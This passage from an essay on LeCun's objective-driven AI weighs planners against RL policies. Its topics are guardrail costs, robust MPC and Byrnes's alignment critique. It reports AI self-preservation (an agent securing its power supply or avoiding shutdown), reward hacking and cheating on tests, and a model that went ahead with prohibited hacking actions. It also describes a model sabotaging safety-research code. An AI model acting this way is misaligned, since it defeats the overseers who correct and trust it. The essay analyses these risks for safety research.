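A planner can also choose actions by their effect on the final task, so this result doesn't refute LeCun's general argument. But it is a reason not to split a task into a path and a controller that follows it, which is close to what a hierarchical JEPA does with its subgoals. Replanning the subgoals often would reduce the problem. The policy also trained in a simulator that engineers had built from known physics, where its many crashes did no damage. Not every task has such a simulator, and some skills need far more practice. Sobal and colleagues cite a robot hand that used the equivalent of 100 years of experience to learn to handle a Rubik's cube.

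Members of the same research group later combined the two methods. In their actor-critic MPC, RL trains a network to set the cost function for a small MPC controller, which plans the drone's commands. The group flew real drones this way and found that the built-in planner helped in conditions unlike those in training. RL supplied the objective and MPC made the immediate decisions, the reverse of using RL only when a plan fails.

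### World models inside trained policies

The contrast between policies and planners assumes that a policy trained on reward doesn't contain a world model. *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead* (Freeman, Metz and Ha, 2019) showed that reward alone can produce one. Its agent had to swing a pole upright on a moving cart, but saw the real scene only some of the time. The rest of the time it saw the output of a second network, which received the agent's previous observation and action. Both networks were trained only to increase the reward, with no objective for prediction.

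The agent still solved the task when it saw one frame in ten, and about half the time when it saw one in twenty. The second network had learned to fill the gaps with something like predictions. Some new policies trained entirely inside that network could swing up the real pole and balance it briefly. The network was accurate mainly about the swing, the hard part of the task, because occasional observations of the real pole were enough for balancing. Freeman and colleagues also trained a network of the same size to predict the next observation, and it was worse for training new policies. Making the prediction network ten times wider removed the difference.

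In 2025, Jonathan Richens and colleagues proved more generally that if an agent can achieve a wide range of goals with several steps, its choices reveal how its environment works. Suppose the cup-pushing robot can choose between two goals: making the cup skid at most 20 times in 100 pushes, or more than 20 times. A capable robot will choose the likelier one. Repeating the choice with different numbers in place of 20 gives an estimate of how often the cup skids. The estimate is more accurate when the agent is more capable and can achieve goals with more steps.

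The theorem covers environments with a limited number of states that the agent can see in full. It doesn't apply to agents that care only about the next step, and it doesn't show that an agent consults a model when it acts. Thomas Bush and colleagues found evidence the same year that one agent does. It had been trained with model-free RL to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Its internal activity represented where it would move and where the boxes would go, and changing those representations changed its behaviour. The agent also solved more puzzles when it had extra time to compute before moving.

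These findings support LeCun's view that capable agents need to predict the world, but they weaken his case that researchers must build the model and the search separately. They don't show that RL is efficient, because Freeman and colleagues' method needed many attempts at a task, and the model it produced was poor at whatever that task didn't require. A separate world model trained by prediction can learn from recordings made for other purposes, and engineers can test its predictions directly.

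### The remaining disagreement

Few of these researchers would object to an agent that learns a model by prediction, estimates long-term costs, turns some of its plans into habits and searches for a new plan when a situation is unfamiliar. The researchers disagree about how much of the agent's behaviour should come from each part, and about whether real rewards should keep shaping that behaviour.

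Whether to train a planner or search each time depends partly on how often the task recurs. LePlanner's training used about 51 million predictions for most tasks, as many as CEM uses to make roughly 1,100 plans. Calculating gradients may triple the computation, but an agent that plans ten times per episode would recoup it within a few hundred episodes. Search makes more sense for a task that the agent will do only once, or whose cost function changes often. LeCun mostly has new tasks in mind, while companies that deploy robots may want the same job done thousands of times.

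LeCun disagrees with Silver and Sutton more sharply on the second question. An agent can learn values from recordings and a hand-written cost function, as in Destrade and colleagues' experiments. But if that function leaves out something people care about, such as whether a meal tastes good, the agent needs feedback on what it actually did. If it must learn many such preferences, RL from real outcomes would be part of its ordinary training.

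A fair test of the first question would compare a search with a trained controller, using the same frozen world model, on tasks whose cost functions the controller had never trained on. Bansal and colleagues tested only goals taken from recordings, at a distance they had trained the controller for.

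## Whether planning makes agents easier to control

LeCun's sixth premise, that explicit costs make an agent controllable, doesn't depend on how many trials RL needs. A planner has practical advantages because its operators can change its goal without retraining it and check each plan before the agent acts. But a safety rule in a planner applies only to the outcomes the world model predicts. Control engineers can turn such a rule into a guarantee if they know how wrong the model can be, but this is hard to establish for a model learned from video.

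### Objective-driven AI

LeCun calls his design *objective-driven AI*. In his Harvard slides, he divides the planner's cost into a task objective, which measures distance to the goal, and guardrail objectives, which he calls "immutable objective terms that ensure safety". The planner applies the task objective to the end of the predicted path and the guardrails to every state along it. A hierarchical planner would have guardrails at each level, so that an upper level couldn't set an unsafe subgoal.

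The fixed terms go back to the intrinsic cost in the 2022 paper. LeCun wrote that neither learning nor outsiders should be able to change this cost, to keep the agent from drifting towards bad behaviour. An agent that could retrain its own cost could reduce its discomfort that way instead of doing its job. He also argued that writing an objective is easier than programming behaviour, and that it is more robust because the agent can find another way to its goal when conditions change.

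LeCun made a stronger claim in February 2026, in a dispute with Yoshua Bengio, a fellow winner of the 2018 Turing Award. Bengio had said that AI systems should make predictions without having goals, because goals could give them dangerous drives. In a reply reproduced in *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026), LeCun wrote that no system can do anything useful without an objective. He argued that designers should build systems that can do nothing except fulfil the goals people give them, and that are built so that they must obey their guardrails. He agreed with Bengio that language models are unsafe, but said this was because they have no objectives and merely emulate the people who wrote their training text.

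If the owner of a table-clearing robot wants the glasses left on the table, a planner needs only a new cost term. An engineer can also inspect where the planner expects each dish to end up, though with a JEPA this requires another network to translate latent states into positions or pictures, and the translation may be wrong. The planner also applies its guardrails to every new plan, whereas a training penalty only makes a policy less likely to do harm in situations like the ones it trained on.

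A policy can have that last advantage too. Kim Wabersich and Melanie Zeilinger, who work on control theory, developed a *predictive safety filter* that checks the actions proposed by any controller, including a policy trained by RL. The filter uses a model to look for a safe way to continue after the proposed action. If it finds one, it allows the action. Otherwise, it changes the action as little as it can. So an agent needs a model and a constraint to get this protection, but it doesn't have to choose its actions by search.

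### Penalties and constraints

LeCun describes guardrails both as costs and as constraints, and the difference matters. Let $J(\mathbf a)$ be the task cost of a plan, and let $g(\hat z_k)$ be above zero whenever the predicted state $\hat z_k$ is unsafe. A planner can treat the guardrail as a penalty with weight $w$,

$$\min_{\mathbf a}\; J(\mathbf a) + w\sum_k g(\hat z_k)$$

or as a hard constraint that rules out unsafe plans altogether:

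$$\min_{\mathbf a}\; J(\mathbf a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(\hat z_k) \le 0 \;\text{ for every } k$$

Suppose a robot clearing a table chooses the plan with the lowest total penalty, and each second adds 1. One plan takes 20 seconds and bumps a diner's elbow, and another goes round the diner and takes 50 seconds. If a bump adds 25, the totals are 45 and 50, so the robot bumps the diner. If a bump adds 100, the robot goes round. But if a second diner then blocks the way and the detour takes 150 seconds, the robot chooses the plan with the bump, which totals 120.

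The designer can prevent this by making the penalty larger than anything the robot could gain on the task. If no plan can take longer than ten minutes, a penalty above 600 always outweighs the time saved, and the robot will bump a diner only if every plan involves a bump. But this works only when outcomes are certain. With a penalty of 1,000, a 1% chance of a bump adds an expected penalty of 10, so the robot would accept that risk to save 11 seconds.

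LeCun's slides also allow for planning against the worst case instead of the average. That would rule out the risky plan, but almost any movement near people could conceivably end badly, so the robot might have no plan left. It would then need a fallback such as stopping, which is usually safe for a robot holding a plate but not for a car on a motorway. Worst-case planning also conflicts with the curiosity LeCun wants. In his conversation with Manyika, he says that an agent should notice which actions have outcomes it can't predict reliably, then try them to improve its model. Near a diner, the guardrail would have to take priority over this kind of experimenting.

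The 2022 design has a further weakness. Its intrinsic cost is a weighted sum,

$$IC(s) = \sum_i u_i\, IC_i(s)$$

in which the terms $IC_i$ are fixed, but the configurator sets the weights $u_i$ so that the agent can focus on different subgoals. If it sets the weight for collisions to zero, the guardrail disappears although nobody has touched its formula. The later slides, which separate guardrails from the task, suggest an obvious fix: keep the guardrail weights out of the configurator's reach.

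### Clearing the table

Even a hard constraint can fail, because the planner checks it against predictions. A robot that rejects every plan in which its model predicts that its arm will touch a person can still hit someone if the prediction is wrong.

The robot could still push a pan of hot soup off the table and onto a child. The arm touches nobody and the table ends up clear, so the plan satisfies both the task and the guardrail. The cost function leaves out something people care about, and a more accurate model would only help the robot carry out the plan more reliably. The designer can add a term for spills and another for knives, but has to think of each danger or learn about it from an accident. Designers of RL rewards face the same difficulty.

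The encoder can also leave the person out of the latent state. A JEPA is supposed to ignore what it can't predict, and LeCun told Manyika that animate objects are much harder to predict than inanimate ones. Suppose the encoder gives the same latent state to two scenes, only one of which has a hand behind the water jug. Any guardrail that uses only the latent state must then give both scenes the same score. A larger penalty or a better search wouldn't help, but a distance scanner wired directly to the guardrail might. Leaving out velocities, as LeWorldModel's latent states do, would also be dangerous if the hand were moving towards the robot.

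A third possibility is that the latent state includes the hand but the model mispredicts its movement. If the diner is about to reach for a glass, and is equally likely to reach 30 centimetres to the left or to the right, a model that averages the two outcomes puts the hand in the middle. The planner sends the arm to the left, where the model predicts no hand, and half the time the hand is there. In his slides, LeCun proposes a model that can represent several outcomes, which would let the planner avoid both sides.

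Finally, the search can find a plan that only looks safe. Suppose the model and guardrail together recognise 99.9% of dangerous plans. The planner considers 9,000 plans, of which 3,000 are dangerous, and these are also the fastest because they cut straight past the diner. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one dangerous plan passes the check is

$$1 - 0.999^{3000} \approx 95\%$$

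The planner will then choose a dangerous plan, because it is faster than all the safe ones. Real errors aren't independent, since similar plans tend to pass or fail together. But the example shows why a guardrail's accuracy on ordinary plans is weak evidence of its accuracy on the plan a search selects.

A planner can leave a record of its predictions, which helps engineers find the cause of an accident. If it predicted contact and went ahead, the penalty for contact was too small. If it correctly predicted that the soup would fall, the cost function was missing a term. If it predicted that the diner's hand would be somewhere else, the engineers should check the encoder and the world model. An ordinary policy outputs an action without any prediction to compare with what happened.

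### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, criticizes the 2022 design in detail in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). He shares many of LeCun's assumptions about how advanced AI will work, but argues that LeCun has not shown how to choose an intrinsic cost that would make a very capable agent safe, or how to ensure that the learned critic judges unfamiliar plans correctly.

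LeCun suggested that the intrinsic cost might include equivalents of hunger, pain and curiosity. Byrnes replies that each could bring the agent into conflict with people. If a low battery raises the cost and the model predicts that people might not recharge the agent, it can lower its expected cost by securing its own power supply. This is an example of *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different goals have similar reasons to seek resources and avoid being switched off. Removing hunger from the list wouldn't solve the problem, because an agent designing a better solar cell also needs to obtain resources and keep running.

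The paper also suggests social drives, such as finding human company and praise rewarding. LeCun doesn't specify how to build them, so Byrnes considers a plausible method. People rate video frames on questions such as whether nearby humans are joyful or in pain, a network learns to reproduce the ratings, and the designers freeze that network inside the intrinsic cost. An agent could then get excellent scores by strapping people to beds and keeping them on opioids while they thanked it. Byrnes uses this example to show how far a high score can be from what people want, and doesn't predict that it would happen.

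The frozen network would have to rate scenes unlike its training data, and the critic would have to estimate the future cost of unfamiliar plans. A planner makes this harder because it searches for plans that these networks score well, including those they score well by mistake. In one of Byrnes's examples, an agent learns that watching films of happy people lowers its cost, then edits the films until strange textures lower it more than any real person could. The planner is exploiting errors in its cost, much as it can exploit errors in its world model. Byrnes sees some promise in penalising unfamiliar plans, but warns that the simplest penalties would also stop the agent from learning or inventing anything new.

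In the discussion below the post, Byrnes raises a more technical problem. The intrinsic cost is supposed to stay fixed, but its inputs are latent states from an encoder that keeps learning. Suppose the encoder's new latent space is a rotated copy of the old one. Distances between states are unchanged, so neither the prediction loss nor SIGReg favours either version. But the combination of numbers that used to indicate a hand near the gripper now indicates something else, so the intrinsic cost gives the wrong scores. Engineers could freeze the encoder, which limits what the agent can learn, or retrain the intrinsic cost after every change, which means it is no longer fixed.

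The objection is most serious for agents that can plan over long periods and understand people well. A robot that plans only a few seconds ahead can't scheme to secure its power supply, though it can still cause accidents. Byrnes also acknowledges that this kind of design gives engineers more ways to intervene, because they know which part is the world model and which is the critic.

Another forum post, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, answers Byrnes by proposing changes to the architecture, including a separate "Altruism Controller". It concedes that the result would not be provably safe, but points out that training chatbots on human ratings isn't either. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks current methods are safe, but it doesn't support LeCun's claim that a planner's design forces it to obey its guardrails.

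LeCun's later statements address the problem only in general terms. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he expects guardrails to make AI safe by construction and compares this to making aircraft safe through careful engineering and regulation. His slides show where guardrails belong in the architecture, but not how to write one for a learned latent space.

Some critics also see no safety difference between planning and RL. *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI*, a post from July 2026, argues that both methods, if they worked well enough, would tend to produce ruthless agents. It says today's language models mostly avoid this danger because they learn mainly by imitation. LeCun takes nearly the opposite view, that language models are unsafe because they imitate people and planners are safe because they pursue objectives. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath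 ASI* likewise attributes the threat to agents that have a world model, an actor and a critic, as LeCun's 2022 design does.

### What control engineers can guarantee

LeCun's claim has a precise version in robust model predictive control (MPC), a branch of control engineering. The engineer assumes that the model's error at each step never exceeds a known limit $\delta$, then proves that the controller will satisfy its constraints for any errors within that limit.

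Suppose the robot's gripper must stay out of a marked zone around a diner, and the model's prediction of where the gripper will be is off by at most 1 centimetre per step. If errors simply add up, a prediction $k$ steps ahead can be off by $k$ centimetres. The planner therefore accepts a plan only if its predicted distance from the zone, $\hat d_k$, satisfies

$$\hat d_k \ge k\,\delta \qquad \text{for } k = 1, \dots, H$$

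A ten-step plan must end at least 10 centimetres from the zone. After the first action, the gripper and every later point of the old plan may be 1 centimetre closer to the zone than predicted. But each later point is now one step nearer in time, so it needs 1 centimetre less clearance and is still acceptable. The robot can complete a new ten-step plan by adding a final movement of 1 centimetre away from the zone. The same argument applies after every step, so a robot that starts with an acceptable plan will always have another.

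The margin grows with the horizon, and a 50-step plan would have to end half a metre away. In 2005, David Mayne and colleagues published a standard remedy, now known as *tube MPC*. They added a simple feedback rule that pulls the system back towards its planned path between one plan and the next. If the rule halves the deviation $e$ at each step and the model error adds at most 1 centimetre, then

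$$e_{k+1} \le 0.5\,e_k + 1$$

A deviation that starts at zero never exceeds 2 centimetres, so a margin of 2 centimetres is enough for a plan of any length.

These proofs depend on the zone staying still. If a diner's hand can move at 1.6 metres per second and each step lasts a tenth of a second, the hand can come 16 centimetres closer in one step. A robot arm may not be able to retreat that fast, so engineers may have to settle for a weaker guarantee, such as that the arm will stop before anyone touches it.

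A learned world model makes $\delta$ much harder to justify. The proof requires the largest error for any action the planner might choose, not the average error on recordings. Tian and colleagues' wall-task model had a normal error on held-out recordings, yet its planner kept choosing actions that were too large. $\delta$ also has to be in physical units, and a small error in a JEPA's latent state could correspond to a change in the lighting or to a 10-centimetre error in the position of a person's arm.

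In 2013, Anil Aswani and colleagues described a controller that uses a learned model without relying on it for safety. It predicts performance with the learned model and checks the constraints with a simpler one that has a known limit on its error. The table-clearing robot could use a JEPA to decide how to stack the plates, and use equations for its joints and readings from a distance scanner to keep its arm away from people. This is closer to LeCun's comparison with aircraft than a guardrail in latent space would be, because it relies on quantities that engineers can measure and test. It protects only against dangers they can describe in those quantities, so it would keep the arm from hitting the diner but might not keep the robot from spilling the soup.

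### Agents that game their rewards

Trained agents have long exploited flaws in their rewards, a behavior called *reward hacking*. In 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described an RL agent that played a boat-racing game in which hitting targets earned points. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat repeatedly crashed and caught fire and never finished the race, but the agent scored about 20% more than human players on average.

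Language-model agents now cheat on tests as well. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, counted an agent as cheating if it went outside the permitted scope of a task or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. Nobody had prompted the models to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, raised concerns about prohibited actions in hacking exercises but carried them out anyway. NIST, the American standards agency, found agents solving test problems with information they wouldn't have had in the real setting. Both agencies searched the records with automated tools, which they warn may have missed cases.

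Cases like these don't show that RL causes cheating. A finished model has usually been through both pretraining and RL, and its behaviour in a test doesn't show which one caused the cheating. Imitating human text could contribute, because people cheat and write about cheating. LeCun himself blames imitation for making language models unsafe, so he can't simply count their cheating as evidence against RL.

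Following one model through training gives better evidence about the role of RL. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a pretrained model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then trained it by RL on real programming tasks whose tests it could pass by cheating. The model learned to cheat during RL, and it also began to behave badly in other settings, for example by sabotaging code for safety research. Since the documents had told it how to cheat, the experiment doesn't show how often RL alone would produce such behaviour, but it does show that rewarding a model for passing flawed tests can teach it to use tricks it already knows about, and that it can then misbehave beyond the original task.

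### A planner with the wrong cost

Planning alone would not prevent reward hacking. If driving in circles has the lowest cost, a good search will find it. In 2013, the programmer Tom Murphy published a system for playing Nintendo games that came close to a pure test of this, because it used no RL and planned with a copy of the game, which served as a perfect model. It derived its objective from recordings of a person playing, by finding numbers in the console's memory that tended to rise, and then searched for button presses that would raise those numbers. In Tetris, it stacked the blocks badly, then paused the game just before it would have lost and left it paused.

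*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, compared search with RL directly in language models. The researchers used a large scoring network as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller networks to predict its scores. They then optimised a chatbot's answers against the smaller networks, either with RL or by search, which meant generating up to 60,000 answers to a question and keeping the one with the highest score. With both methods, the smaller network's score kept rising while the large network's score rose and then fell. When the two methods reached the same score from the smaller network, their scores from the large network were similar.

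This result bears on LeCun's suggestion that chatbots should plan their answers using a network that predicts human ratings. The simplest way to do that is to generate many answers and pick the one with the highest predicted rating, but this didn't prevent the scores from being gamed. However, the method only selects among answers the chatbot would already give. It has no world model or separate guardrails, so the result doesn't settle how LeCun's full design would behave.

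A planner with a faulty cost may still behave differently from an RL agent with a faulty reward. The planner may exploit the fault at its first opportunity, whereas an RL agent usually has to discover the exploit during training, when engineers have a chance to notice it. On the other hand, a planner with a short horizon can't find exploits whose benefits come much later. Engineers can also correct a planner's cost and change its behaviour from the next plan on. In an RL agent, the old reward has already shaped the policy's weights, and MacDiarmid and colleagues' results suggest that the effects may extend beyond one task.

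The table-clearing robot would make a good test. Engineers could give a planner and an RL policy the same world model and the same faulty cost function, which ignores spills, and count how often each spills soup. They could then add a penalty for spills and measure how much practice each needs to stop spilling. The planner should need none, unless it relies on a critic or an amortised planner trained on the old cost function, which the engineers would have to retrain.
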